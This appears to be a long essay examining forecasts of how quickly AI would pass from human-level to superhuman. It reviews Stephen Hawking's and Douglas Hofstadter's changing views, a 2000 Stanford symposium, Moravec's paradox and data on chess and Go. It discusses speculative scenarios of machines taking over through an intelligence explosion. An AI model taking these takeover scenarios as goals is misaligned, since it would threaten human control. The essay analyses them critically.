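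In September 2001 the German magazine *Focus* asked Hawking which was more likely to succeed mankind, robots with superior intelligence or genetically engineered humans. *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over* (Angelica, 2001) published his original English answer. He said genetic engineering would be slow because people would have to wait about 18 years to see the effect of a change, whereas computers double their speed and memory every 18 months. He saw "a real danger that computers will develop intelligence, and take over". He urged people to quickly develop direct connections between brains and computers, so that computers would add to human intelligence.

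The newspapers had reported something different. In *Hawking*, an article in *The Independent*, Carrell (2001) wrote that Hawking wanted genetic engineering to stop computers overtaking people. Angelica blamed the difference on translation into German and back. But the reports weren't entirely unfair, because Hawking had said at the White House that humans needed to become more complex "if biological systems are to keep ahead of electronic ones". He repeated the English version almost word for word in October, in *Roger Highfield talks to Stephen Hawking about life, the universe and everything* (2001).

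By these figures, computers double in power 12 times, becoming about 4,000 times as powerful, while one engineered generation grows up. But Hawking was comparing how long computers take to double in power with how long engineered children take to grow up. He didn't say how much more intelligent the children would be, or how much intelligence a computer gains when its speed doubles.

In *Response to Stephen Hawking*, Kurzweil (2001) agreed with Hawking that computers were accelerating but called genetic engineering "absurdly slow". Kurzweil had recommended connecting brains to computers for years, though he thought even this would keep people level with AI for only a couple of extra decades, until about the middle of the century.

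The comparison with evolution shows that machines would outpace people, but not how long they would take to go from human level to superhuman. If they took 500 years, human DNA would change by only about 500 bits, and people would still fall behind. Forty years and four hours are both far too short for evolution to make any difference.

People also improve by means other than evolution, as Hawking had explained in 1996 with his figures about books. But he saw a limit, since someone who read a book a day would need about 15,000 years to get through a national library, so people have to specialise more and more narrowly. This limit is a better reason than slow evolution to expect a short interval, because a machine that had read the whole library would have a large advantage as soon as it could reason as well as an ordinary person.

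### "Possible", "would" and "may"

Hawking became widely known for his views on AI in 2014. In May of that year he wrote *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* for *The Independent* with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They wrote that "an explosive transition is possible", based on Good's argument, and used Vinge's word "singularity" for the result. Like Good, they began with a machine that was already superhuman, so they did not discuss the step before that.

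Hawking was less cautious that December, when a BBC interviewer asked about the new software he used to communicate. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* (2014) reports that he feared what might happen if people built a machine at least as intelligent as themselves. He said it would "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate", and that people could not compete because they evolve slowly.

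This is the nearest Hawking came to saying that a runaway would begin at the human level, but the mention of a machine as intelligent as people is the BBC's paraphrase, and it also covers machines well above that level. The Financial Times' *Hawking warns on rise of the machines* (2014), published the same month, reports that he thought AI might be dangerous "in the not-too-distant future" if it could improve its own design. That phrase refers to when the danger might arrive, not to how quickly the machine would improve afterwards.

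An ever-increasing rate can still be slow. If the first redesign takes ten years and each later one takes a tenth less time than the one before, the rate never stops increasing, but the first five redesigns take about 41 years. Anna, the invented forecaster who expects forty years between human-level and superhuman AI, could therefore agree with everything Hawking told the BBC.

He was more precise in October 2015, when he answered questions from Reddit users. Tegmark (2015) republished the answers in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. One user asked how intelligent AI could become before people had taken it far enough. Hawking placed the line where "an AI becomes better than humans at AI design" and can therefore improve itself repeatedly without human help. If this happens, he wrote, "we may face an intelligence explosion" that would ultimately produce machines further above us in intelligence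 than we are above snails.

Good required a machine that surpassed everyone at every intellectual activity, but Hawking's needs to surpass them only at designing AI. This differs from human-level AI, because most people can't design AI. If machines match an ordinary person first and overtake the specialists later, the interval includes the time they take to learn the specialists' work. Kurzweil made this point with his hundred people from a shopping mall. If machines overtake the specialists while still failing at things most people find easy, the explosion could start before human-level AI exists, and there might be hardly any interval. Hawking did not say which order he expected.

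Hawking's condition also requires that the AI improve itself "without human help." Even the best designer in the world would fail to meet it if it still needed people to run its experiments and build its chips. Its progress would then depend partly on how fast those people worked.

When another Reddit user asked whether he was warning about current breakthroughs or the distant future, Hawking said the distant future, and that AI researchers had no consensus about how long it would take to build "human-level AI and beyond". But he thought it might take decades to work out how to make AI beneficial, and wanted researchers to start at once rather than "the night before the first strong AI is switched on". This advice makes most sense if people cannot count on having those decades after human-level AI arrives. Even a small chance of a short interval between human-level and superhuman AI would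 be reason enough to start early, so one can accept the advice without believing that the interval will be short.

Hawking brought forward the date at which he expected machines to overtake people. In 1998 he thought that little would happen within a century. At a London conference in 2015, quoted in *Stephen Hawking on A.I*, he said that computers would overtake humans "at some point within the next 100 years". He did not say that the change would be any faster once it began. *Stephen Hawking Sounds the Alarm on Artificial Intelligence* (Price, 2017) also gives no timescale for the AI that Hawking described to *Wired* in 2017, which would improve and replicate itself until it was a new form of life.

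*Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?*, the AI chapter of his last book, *Brief Answers to the Big Questions* (2018), combines sentences from these earlier texts with a few changes. Colleagues and family completed the book after his death, so it is unclear who made the changes. "If this happens" has become "when", although an intelligence explosion is still something we "may" face. The prediction from the BBC interview now begins "The concern is that". The chapter also uses both of his starting points, an AI better than people at AI design and a machine with superhuman intelligence, but doesn't explain how long it might take to get from one to the other.

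The chapter also covers whether people could slow the process down. The BBC had quoted Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who believed that people would remain in charge of the technology "for a decently long time". In the chapter, the belief is that humans can "command the rate of technology" for a decently long time, and Hawking responds, "I am not so sure".

### No ceiling at the human level

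The claim about physics is the most secure of the three. In the 2014 article, Hawking and his co-authors wrote that no physical law prevents particles from performing more advanced computations than they do in human brains. Evolution is very unlikely to have reached the physical limit, because it was working with cells that have to fit inside a skull.

A rough calculation supports them. The IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that a computer must release a minimum amount of heat for each bit it erases. A brain runs on about 20 watts, which at body temperature would be enough for roughly 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second. Kurzweil estimated that a brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Even if each calculation erased a hundred bits, physics would allow thousands of times as much computing for the same power, and a machine can use far more than 20 watts. The article's further statement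 that there are "no fundamental limits to what can be achieved" is too strong, since Landauer's limit is one, but that limit allows far more computing than a brain does.

The 2018 chapter has a different argument, which goes roughly as follows.

1. An earthworm's brain works in much the same way as a computer.
2. Human brains evolved from simpler ones, so they cannot differ qualitatively from an earthworm's.
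3. Conclusion: computers can in principle match human intelligence, "or even better it".

The second step is doubtful, because many small changes can add up to a difference in kind. Earthworms, for example, don't have even a rudimentary version of algebra. The argument also shows at most that computers can do as well as people. The conclusion that they can do better has to rest on the claim about physics.

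Neither argument bears on how long the step beyond the human level would take. Someone who expects superhuman AI to take centuries can accept everything Hawking said about particles. His 1998 lecture included a good example of the difference between what is possible and what will happen soon. He recalled that the film *2001* showed a base on the Moon and a crewed flight to Jupiter, and he couldn't see people managing that in the three years left. Physics permits both, but in 2026 there is still no Moon base and nobody has flown to Jupiter.

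### What a physicist's authority adds

Several critics objected that Hawking was speaking outside his field, a habit the magazine *Skeptic* called "expert-creep". Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, complained in WBUR's *We Hardly Understand Anything* (2016) of scientists outside AI "who have misinterpreted AI". In a 2017 interview reproduced in *Rodney Brooks talking good sense about robots again* (2017), he named Hawking and the astronomer Martin Rees as people who warned about AI without working in it. The law professor Ryan Calo, quoted in The Irish Times' *Sorry Elon Musk, machines will not win* (2017), wrote that claims of an AI apocalypse came almost exclusively from people with "no formal training in the field", including Hawking.

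Calo was wrong about who made such claims. Russell, who wrote the 2014 article with Hawking, also co-wrote a standard AI textbook. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Dafoe and Russell added Turing, Good and Minsky to the list of people who had pointed to the risks. They also cited Bostrom's survey of the hundred most-cited AI researchers, in which more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly. The survey is evidence of concern among specialists, but their answers about speed varied widely.

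Brooks's more substantial point was that people who build AI know how hard it is to get anything to work well enough to sell. If that is still true above the human level, a machine that designs its own successor will also have to get its design working, and each round of redesign could take longer than outsiders expect. He also told WBUR that a computer's skill at one task may not carry over to others as a person's does, giving the example of chess programs that could outplay any human but couldn't play tic-tac-toe. That point has dated badly, since a single language model can now play both games and write a program to play them better.

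Hawking's training is much more relevant to whether physics allows superhuman machines than to how quickly anyone could build them, which depends on research, factories and money. Dafoe and Russell recalled that Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed energy from atoms as "moonshine" in September 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. They were warning against ruling a technology out, but the example is equally a reason not to trust a great physicist's sense of timing.

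Hawking's own predictions of timing were no better. In 1980 he gave even odds that physicists would find a complete theory of the universe within twenty years. In 1998 he gave the same odds for the next twenty years, but physicists had not found the theory by 2018. In 2001 he told Highfield only that there was a good chance of finding it by the end of the century.

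## Douglas Hofstadter: from doubt to alarm

Douglas Hofstadter changed his mind more than any of the other five. He agreed with Hawking that physics allows machines to think, but for most of his career he expected people to need hundreds of years to build anything like a human mind, and he doubted that "superhuman" meant anything definite. In 2023, however, he said that machines would soon eclipse us.

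Near the end of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter listed ten questions about AI with his guesses at the answers. One question was whether programs would ever become "superintelligent". He wrote that he didn't know, and that it wasn't clear the concept even made sense.

His reason was that human intelligence depends on how fast we think. If our reflexes were ten times faster or slower, he suggested, we might have developed entirely different concepts for describing the world. A glass, for example, takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from a table. To a mind a thousand times faster than ours, the fall would seem to last nearly seven minutes, and such a mind might never form our idea of an accident. Hofstadter thought we might have very little in common with a creature like that. He also wondered whether there could be music that is to Bach what Bach is to folk tunes, and whether he would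 recognise it if he heard it.

Vinge had imagined a mind that was human in everything except speed. If Hofstadter was right, a mind that had always run that fast would not think like a human at all, and people might be unable to judge whether it was smarter than they were or only different. In that case, they could not tell when superhuman AI had arrived or how long it had taken. This is less of a problem if superhuman AI means a machine that is far better at work people already do, because people can see that a bridge stands up or that a drug cures a disease without understanding how the designer thought of it.

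Hofstadter wrote that if people ever reached human-level AI, they would pursue superintelligence next, and so would the AI programs, which would be just as curious about it. This resembles Good's argument, but Hofstadter did not estimate how long the work might take.

Another of the ten questions was whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast. Hofstadter guessed that it might not. A calculator stores the number 2 as a pattern of bits, but a machine that thought about 2 as people do would connect it with couples, even numbers, the dots on dominoes and words that sound like "two". These associations would slow down its arithmetic. Engineers could give it a calculator, but people can use calculators too. Kurzweil expected machines to surpass us quickly because a human-level machine would keep a computer's speed and memory. If Hofstadter's guess was right, such a machine might lose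 much of that advantage as it learned to think.

### Fluid concepts and strange loops

Hofstadter thought people understand a situation by finding its essence, usually through an analogy with something they already know. His research group studied this with letter puzzles. In one, *abc* changes to *abd*, and the question is what *xyz* should change to. Most people describe the first change as replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, but no letter comes after *z*. A literal-minded solver might replace the *z* with a *d* and answer *xyd*. Another might treat the alphabet as a circle and answer *xya*. Hofstadter preferred *wyz*, which comes from seeing *xyz* as a mirror image of *abc* and moving the first letter back one place.

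A computer can list all 17,576 three-letter strings almost instantly, but recognizing why *wyz* is a good answer requires letting "last" become "first" and "next" become "previous" when the situation calls for it. Hofstadter called concepts that can shift in this way fluid. In a podcast interview with the game designer Amy Jo Kim (Kim, in *Doug Hofstadter*), he recalled thinking of AI as the art of making very rigid systems behave as if they were fluid.

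His other main idea was about self-reference. Early in the twentieth century, Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead tried to base mathematics on a formal system in which no statement could refer to itself. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel got around this restriction by numbering the system's symbols and formulas, so that a statement about numbers could also be about formulas. He then constructed a statement that means, in effect, that it has no proof within the system. Hofstadter told Kim that this reminded him of the brain, which consists of inanimate molecules and yet produces a self that can think about itself. He called this kind of structure a strange loop. In *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007), which Cass reviewed for *IEEE Spectrum*, he argued that our self-awareness comes from such loops.

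Hofstadter never thought that minds had to be biological. In a 2002 essay called "Staring Emmy Straight in the Eye", he wrote that he could imagine thought in silicon as easily as in carbon. But he expected a thinking machine to have the same degree of complexity and the same general kind of mental architecture as a person. He did not expect full human intelligence to come from "something far simpler, architecturally speaking, than a human brain". (The passage appears in the comments on the LessWrong post *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*.)

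If he was right, faster chips alone would do little, and Moravec's curve could not show when human-level AI would arrive. It is less clear how quickly superhuman AI would follow. People who had worked out such an architecture might know how to extend it, or they might find it so intricate that most changes made it worse.

Hofstadter told Kim that he had imagined machines "asymptotically approaching" the human level from beneath, over hundreds of years, and had never imagined that they would surpass it. An asymptotic curve gets closer to a line without reaching it, so his picture had no interval between human-level and superhuman AI. This view makes some sense if AI means copying the human mind, because a copy is usually no better than the original, but less if people can go on changing the program once it works. It also doesn't fit well with his remark in 1979 that superintelligence would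 be the next goal.

### The Stanford symposium

Hofstadter took the opposite view seriously enough to organise two symposia about it, at Indiana University in 1999 and at Stanford on 1 April 2000. The Stanford announcement, which Leitl (2000) forwarded to a mailing list, described Kurzweil's and Moravec's new books as "not the works of crackpots" but called their scenarios surrealistic. The Stanford symposium, "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?", drew 700 to 800 people.

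Hofstadter opened with two cartoons, according to the Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000). In one, a fish scoffs at the idea of life out of water while a frog hops onto land. In the other, a scientist scoffs at the idea of thought in silicon, with a robot from 2150 just out of sight. All the speakers thought that intelligent machines would eventually be possible, but their agreement is weak evidence that they were right, because Hofstadter admitted that he had chosen the panel partly to get that result, according to Slashdot's *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*.

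Kurzweil predicted that by 2050 a $1,000 computer would be at least as powerful as all the human brains on earth combined, according to Craig Kaplan's notes in the Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls* (2000). Moravec compared 1,000-MIPS robots to a guppy and expected his four generations of robots to take thirty or forty years. Both men described decades of steady growth in computing power, which is fast by historical standards, but neither forecast shows how long machines would stay near the human level.

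John Holland, who invented genetic algorithms (programs that improve by a process like natural selection), replied that software was not keeping up. He did not believe that its effectiveness doubled every 18 months or anything close to it. He thought a lizard faces much more complicated problems than a player of chess or Go, and he compared AI to fusion power, where decades of spending had achieved little for lack of good theory. Kurzweil said that something like Moore's law applied to software as well, but when Holland asked why, he mentioned only better tools for programmers. (His example of the production-planning problem, which he used against Allen in 2011, would have been a better answer.)

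Holland also asked Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, how much operating systems had improved in thirty years. *Re* (Davis, 2000) quotes his answer: "The size seems to be Moores Law. Its function is fixed". The audience howled with laughter. An operating system is an odd test, though, because people mostly want it to keep doing the same job.

John Koza, the inventor of genetic programming, tried to measure the problem. He reasoned as follows.

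1. A brain has about 10¹² connections, and each can process information in about a thousandth of a second.
2. One second of brain activity, which he called a brain-second, is therefore about 10¹⁵ operations.
3. His own programs had begun to produce results comparable to human work, such as designs for electronic circuits, when they used between one and three brain-seconds of computing.

If designing a single circuit takes a brain-second or more, evolving a whole mind would take far more. By Koza's count, twenty years of brain activity is about 6 × 10²³ operations. That was far out of reach in 2000, but by 2022 AI companies were using more than that to train a single model.

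Kurzweil answered that once a program has learned something, people can make any number of copies. This is true, so one human-level machine would soon become many, but copying would not make them more intelligent. If each better mind needs its own long and expensive period of evolution or training, the interval between human-level and superhuman AI depends on how quickly someone can supply the computing power. Holland's objection could suggest a shorter interval, since late software was Vinge's reason for expecting a sudden takeoff.

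Joy took Kurzweil's and Moravec's claims seriously, and they frightened him. He had just published an article in *Wired* warning about genetic engineering, self-copying microscopic machines and robots. He argued that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large teams, while these technologies mostly required knowledge. He wanted people to give up developing them, which he called relinquishment. Moravec thought this was impossible because the technologies were too easy to develop. Kurzweil mocked Joy with an invented press release, but conceded near the end of the afternoon that some caution was probably wise.

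Holland preferred regulation and public discussion of the kind that followed the Manhattan Project. He thought the important thing was to avoid mistakes from which people could not recover. That advice is sensible if the change takes decades, but regulation and public discussion can't do much about a takeoff that lasts 100 hours.

Kevin Kelly, the *Wired* editor who had interviewed Vinge, answered the symposium's question with "no way". In *Spiritual Robots*, Kelly (2000) argued that one species rarely replaces another, and that new technologies rarely wipe out old ones. He held up a pocket calculator, which was better at arithmetic than anyone in the room, and pointed out that nobody felt threatened by it. He expected people to create a million or more kinds of mind, each good at different things.

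Hofstadter described a "High IQ" route to disaster, in which intelligent machines take over the earth, and a "Low IQ" route, in which microscopic machines copy themselves until they have consumed it. He had hoped the speakers would help him make sense of all this, but according to the Ceptual Institute report, he said afterwards that he had heard nothing new of the kind he was looking for.

### Hard to believe and hard to refute

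Hofstadter published his thoughts in a 2005 essay, "Moore's Law, Artificial Evolution, and the Fate of Humanity", in a volume in honour of Holland. *Is the singularity near?* (2006), a blog post by someone who heard him speak that year, says the essay discusses his philosophical reservations and calls him one of the less hostile sceptics.

The blogger had heard Hofstadter at the Singularity Summit, a one-day meeting at Stanford in May 2006. Kurzweil spoke first, and Hofstadter followed with more cartoons, this time against Kurzweil's prediction that people would copy their minds into computers (*short attention span theater* (2006)). According to *Ribo, Ribit, Robot, Rabbit, Reboot*, Hofstadter was sceptical of the short timescales and the promises of immortality, but he also worried that mainstream scientists neither took the core ideas seriously nor offered serious arguments against them.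 The blogger thought Hofstadter's best point was that the subject needed much more rigorous discussion.

Documenting the Coming Singularity (2010) reports one of Hofstadter's objections, that technology might follow an S-curve, which rises exponentially at first and then levels off. Early on, an S-curve is hard to tell apart from an exponential. In the simplest S-curve, something that has reached 1% of its final level is still growing at 99% of its original rate, and at 10% it is growing at 90%. Kurzweil's data therefore can't rule out an S-curve with a distant ceiling, or show where the ceiling is. If it is just above the human level, superhuman AI might take a very long time or never arrive, while a ceiling a thousand times higher would make almost no difference to the interval between human-level and superhuman AI. Hofstadter gave no reason to expect a low ceiling rather than a high one.

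In a 2007 interview with *American Scientist*, Hofstadter compared Kurzweil's and Moravec's books to good food blended with dog excrement because they mixed solid ideas with crazy ones so thoroughly that he could hardly separate them. He also complained that people in the field never asked "Is this good?" and only wanted to go faster.

In another interview the following year, he said he would have been "extremely upset" if AI had come anywhere close to human intelligence in the previous thirty years, because it would have made him fear that human minds were not deep (quoted in *Hofstadter on AI*). He liked living in a world where computers were "still very very stupid". He said that if Kurzweil's ideas came to pass, it "would spell the end of human life" (Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future*).

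Hofstadter wanted his doubts about fast progress to be right. That doesn't make them wrong, but he had no estimate of his own to compare with Kurzweil's calculations.

### Fear in private

He was already more worried than most of his public remarks suggested. At a meeting at Google in May 2014, he told about twenty engineers, several of whom had gone into AI because of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, that he was terrified. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, his former doctoral student, went with him and described the meeting in the prologue of *Artificial Intelligence* (Mitchell, 2019).

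Computer chess had given him his first doubts, since he had guessed in 1979 that only a generally intelligent program would ever beat everyone at the game. Music upset him much more. In the same list of guesses, which Unearned Wisdom quotes, he wrote that a program would compose beautiful music one day, "but not soon", because it would first need emotions as complex as ours. He told Mitchell he would have staked his life on this.

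Then he came across EMI, a program by the composer David Cope that wrote music in the style of dead composers. At the Eastman School of Music in Rochester, New York, Hofstadter had a pianist play two mazurkas, a little-known one by Chopin and one by EMI, and asked the audience which was Chopin's. Many of the music faculty chose EMI's. Hofstadter told Mitchell that if a small chip could trivialise minds of such depth, "it would destroy my sense of what humanity is about".

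Google had by then hired Kurzweil. Hofstadter was still very sceptical of Kurzweil's scenarios, but he thought perhaps only the timescale was wrong. He said people might think nothing was happening, and then "all of a sudden, before we know it", computers would be smarter than people. This resembles Vinge's story of researchers who think they are only adjusting some parameters.

Mitchell came to believe that Hofstadter was less afraid of what AI might do than of how easy it might be to build. He feared that intelligence and creativity would turn out to be a "bag of tricks". If so, superhuman AI might soon follow human-level AI, because engineers who reached human level without a deep theory might not need one to go further.

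But EMI is poor evidence for this. It recombined patterns from existing music, so it could imitate Chopin but had no obvious way to surpass him. A machine that learns by imitation might match people quickly, then slow down once it had nobody better to imitate. In 1979 Hofstadter had asked about music as far above Bach as Bach is above folk tunes, and EMI didn't show that a program could write it.

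### Eclipsed "very soon"

Hofstadter was slow to accept that language models had changed anything. In June 2022 he took part in an email debate about GPT-3, which OpenAI had released two years earlier. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who also took part, recalled that Hofstadter was more impressed by its blunders than by its abilities (Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*). That same month Hofstadter wrote in *The Economist* that when someone asked GPT-3 when the Golden Gate Bridge had been carried across Egypt for the second time, it gave the date as October 2016.

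A year later he gave the interview to Kim, which *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* dates to 29 June 2023. He said his whole system of beliefs was collapsing. Computers had beaten the best players at chess and then Go. They had got better at translating, then at answering difficult questions in ordinary language and even at writing poetry. Progress seemed to him to be accelerating, and it had caught him completely off guard.

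Hofstadter still saw plenty of mistakes. ChatGPT had recently claimed to prove that every number of the form 3*n* + 1 is odd, although *n* = 1 gives 4. But he thought the nonsense was becoming rarer. He had long believed that symbols have meaning when they consistently track things in the world, and the new systems' words seemed to him largely to do so. He reasoned that meaning implied ideas, and that ideas implied thinking and some degree of consciousness. He called this a slippery slope and did not know how far down it the machines were.

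Hofstadter said little to Kim about the interval between human-level and superhuman AI. He thought the systems made too many mistakes to be called more intelligent than people. But he said they might well be "far more intelligent" than us "very soon", because they already knew much more than any person and could do in a second what took him an hour.

Kurzweil made this argument in 1999, and it leaves almost no interval between human-level and superhuman AI. It also contradicts Hofstadter's guess that a thinking machine might be slow at sums. He had expected a machine to lose its speed as it acquired human concepts, but language models write much faster than people do, though they can still make mistakes in long calculations that a pocket calculator does perfectly.

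His figures for the machines' speed were loose. An hour's work in a second is a factor of 3,600, but later in the interview he said that they were a billion times faster than he was. Even the smaller figure applies to producing answers that somebody already knows how to produce, so it doesn't show how quickly a machine could discover something new.

When people asked Hofstadter what he meant by "soon", part of him said five years, part of him said twenty, and part of him had no idea. Counting from 2023, machines would eclipse us in 2028 or 2043, but these dates don't tell us how long AI will stay at human level. He added that he might have accepted such a change over hundreds of years, but he compared the change happening over a few years to a tidal wave.

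Hofstadter's alarm is questionable as evidence. He underestimated progress for decades, which is a good reason to drop his old forecasts but doesn't make his new ones reliable. He said himself that he had no way of knowing. His account of what surprised him is more useful, because he had said in advance what he thought machines would be unable to do.

Hofstadter told Kim that signals in a language model travel in only one direction, from input to output, and that he would never have expected deep thinking to come from such a network. Several commenters on the LessWrong post pointed out that there is a loop, because the model produces one word or part of a word at a time and each becomes part of the input for the next. This loop is much simpler than the ones Hofstadter had written about, though, so his surprise was reasonable.

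### What he took back and what he kept

In July 2023 Hofstadter published an article in *The Atlantic* that seemed at odds with his alarm. A reader had asked GPT-4 to explain, in Hofstadter's voice, why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Hofstadter found the result vague, inaccurate and nothing like his own writing, and he warned people not to trust systems that had never experienced anything except text. One commenter on LessWrong found the article and the interview so different that they wondered whether the interview was fake.

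The article and the interview are compatible, because the article was about whether people should rely on what a 2023 model wrote, while in the interview he mainly feared what would come next. He was still alarmed when the columnist David Brooks phoned him that month. Brooks reported an example of the kind of thinking Hofstadter had studied all his life. If someone learns that you haven't read his work and replies that he never wanted you to, you think of sour grapes. Hofstadter said that two years earlier AI could not reliably find the essence of a situation in this way, and that now it was doing so all the time.

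Hofstadter stopped believing that human-level AI was centuries away and that machines would only approach us from below. He also became much less confident that a mind had to be enormously complicated, telling Kim that perhaps the human mind was "not so mysterious" as he had imagined when he wrote his books. This supposed complexity had been his main reason for doubting Moravec and Kurzweil, and without it he had no argument left for a barrier at or just above the human level.

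He kept his theory of the self. In Horgan (2025), *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, an email interview from June of that year, he said that strange loops still explained quite clearly what consciousness and the "I" are. Aaronson questioned how much the theory had to do with intelligence. Aaronson (2026), in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, wrote that AIs now do better than most people at most intellectual work with clear enough standards of success, and that nobody had to design self-reference into them. The ability to talk about themselves had come as a by-product. (He did not count the loop from output to input, which he called mere feedback.)

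This is a good objection to the idea that engineers have to design self-reference into a machine before it can think, but a weaker one to what Hofstadter found in Gödel's proof. Russell tried hard to keep self-reference out of his system, and Gödel showed that the system was rich enough to contain it anyway. A language model that can discuss itself, although nobody planned this, is a rather similar case. But Aaronson's point matters more for the interval between human-level and superhuman AI, because it means that researchers did not need a theory of the self to make machines more capable.

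Mitchell has changed her views much less than Hofstadter, her former teacher. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (August 2026), she explained why she believes AI doesn't "think" or "reason" as people do, and how researchers could better measure what it does. She and Hofstadter started from the same view of concepts and analogy, so their disagreement suggests that this view is not enough to determine how quickly machines will surpass people.

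Hofstadter told Horgan in 2025 that he was still very frightened. He compared humanity to a driver who enters thick fog and presses harder on the accelerator. He thought an intelligence explosion that would change everything was "very possible", though he wasn't sure and could not give a time frame. In about 1993 he had written an essay called "Who will be we, in 2493?", about whether our successors would count as "us". A few years later he changed the year in the title to 2093, and by 2025 he was wondering whether to change it to 2033.

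## Is there a single human level to pass?

Machines have overtaken people in one skill after another since the 1940s, and they are still behind in some. The time between human-level and superhuman AI therefore depends partly on which skills we count. In 1979 Hofstadter guessed that only a generally intelligent program would ever beat everyone at chess. If he had been right, machines would have acquired the main human abilities more or less together, and a chess match could have shown when they reached the human level.

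### Moravec's paradox and the rising water

Moravec's paradox is the observation that computers easily do things people find hard, such as arithmetic and logic, but struggle with things people do without thinking, such as crossing a cluttered room. In 1999 Moravec explained it by evolution. Our ancestors had to recognise things and find their way around in order to find food, escape predators, mate and protect their young, and hundreds of millions of years of selection made brains extremely good at both. Arithmetic did nothing for survival, and people learned to follow arbitrary instructions only once they had language. They still do sums very inefficiently, by picturing numbers as shapes or writing them down.

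Moravec's figures show how inefficiently the brain does general calculation. In 1998 he estimated the brain's power at 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second), but a person's speed at general calculation at under a millionth of a MIPS, or less than one instruction per second. By these estimates, a 500-MIPS computer of that year had only a 200,000th of the brain's power but could calculate at least 500 million times faster than a person.

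Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape and computers as water slowly flooding it. Arithmetic and rote memorisation were in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the mountain peaks. The water began to cover the lowlands around 1950, when computers replaced human calculators and record clerks, and had reached the foothills by 1998. Deep Blue had just beaten Kasparov, and in 1996 a program called EQP had proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. EQP took five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer, with a two-millionth of the power Moravec attributed to a brain. He expected the water to cover the peaks within another half century.

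A lack of training data, as well as evolution, may make a skill hard for machines. Moravec ranked social interaction among the hardest skills, yet language models already hold fluent conversations, which are at least a large part of it. They learned from an enormous amount of written text, but nobody has a comparable record of what people's hands do when they fold a towel. If missing data is a large part of the difficulty, machines could learn the remaining skills fairly quickly once somebody collects it.

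### When the interval starts

Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, argued that if an AI's skills improve at different rates, some of them will be far beyond the human level by the time it has the full set of human skills. In *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, Grace (2015) gave the example of arithmetic, at which any human-level AI built that year would have been much better than people. AI Impacts (2014) had already warned that the first "human-level" machine might seem "very super-human". In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, Muehlhauser (2015) thought that AI might "woosh" past the human level for this reason, unless the abilities most relevant to self-improvement were the last to reach it.

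This doesn't reduce the interval to nothing if we apply the definitions strictly. Both human-level and superhuman AI have to meet their standard across the whole range of intellectual work, so a machine's weakest skills determine both dates. Suppose a machine overtakes ordinary people at mathematics in 2023 and the best mathematicians in 2026, but doesn't match an ordinary person at running a long project until 2030, or surpass the best managers until 2036. It reaches human level in 2030 and becomes superhuman in 2036, so the interval is six years, however good its mathematics was in 2030. In general, the last skill to reach the ordinary level must still improve to well beyond the best people, and the interval is at least as long as that takes.

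This may be the wrong way to count, though, if we want to know how long people have to prepare. In the example, machines already outclass mathematicians four years before the interval begins. If we call a machine superhuman once it is far ahead of people in most fields, superhuman AI could arrive before human-level AI, and there would be no interval.

Which skills to count is also a choice. "Intellectual work" leaves out physical tasks such as folding towels, so two of Moravec's three peaks hardly count towards human-level AI as defined here. Muehlhauser suggested a more exact test, in which the machine would have to perform as well as the median worker in 95 percent of occupations, after no more than six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the cost. He added that someone worried about losing control of AI might instead choose a few occupations, such as AI research, computer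 security and negotiation, and require the skill of a worker at the 90th percentile. The same series of machines could pass these two tests many years apart.

Cost could separate the dates further. AI Impacts asks whether an AI that reproduces a person's work for $10 billion a year is human-level. It would count as human-level for anyone who wants to know what AI can do, but no employer would choose it over a person. The price might fall quickly, but the answer still affects when the interval begins.

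### Chess, Go and photographs

AI Impacts has studied how long machines took to go from a human beginner's level to better than the best people in several skills.

| Skill | Beginner level | Better than the best people | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 |
| Recognising photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) uses Elo ratings, which measure players by their results against each other. A beginner has about 800 points, and the highest human rating on record is 2,882. The starting date comes from a graph by Moravec that gives a 1957 program about 800 points, though AI Impacts couldn't find his source. Estimates for programs of the 1950s and 1960s commonly fall between 800 and 1,200. Deep Blue won in 1997, about forty years after the 1957 program. But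 one match doesn't prove that a machine is the better player overall, so AI Impacts counts up to 2006, when the program Rybka was rated 2,902 and Kasparov 2,851.

Chess programs kept improving at about the same rate after they reached the level of the human champion. They gained about 43 rating points a year between 1957 and 2006, and about 47 a year from 2006 to 2020, when the best was rated 3,558. The comparison is rough, because programs earn their ratings mostly against other programs. Still, the trend looks like Moravec's rising curve, which has no special point at the human level.

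The dates for Go are less certain because early programs didn't play in tournaments. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace 2020) relied partly on a programmer's informed guesses. AlphaGo, from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, and a version released that October won 89 of 100 games against the May version. Yet even at Go, a machine can be far better than the best people overall and worse than a club player in one respect. In 2023 an amateur repeatedly beat a leading Go program by slowly surrounding a group of its stones, a threat that ordinary players would have noticed.

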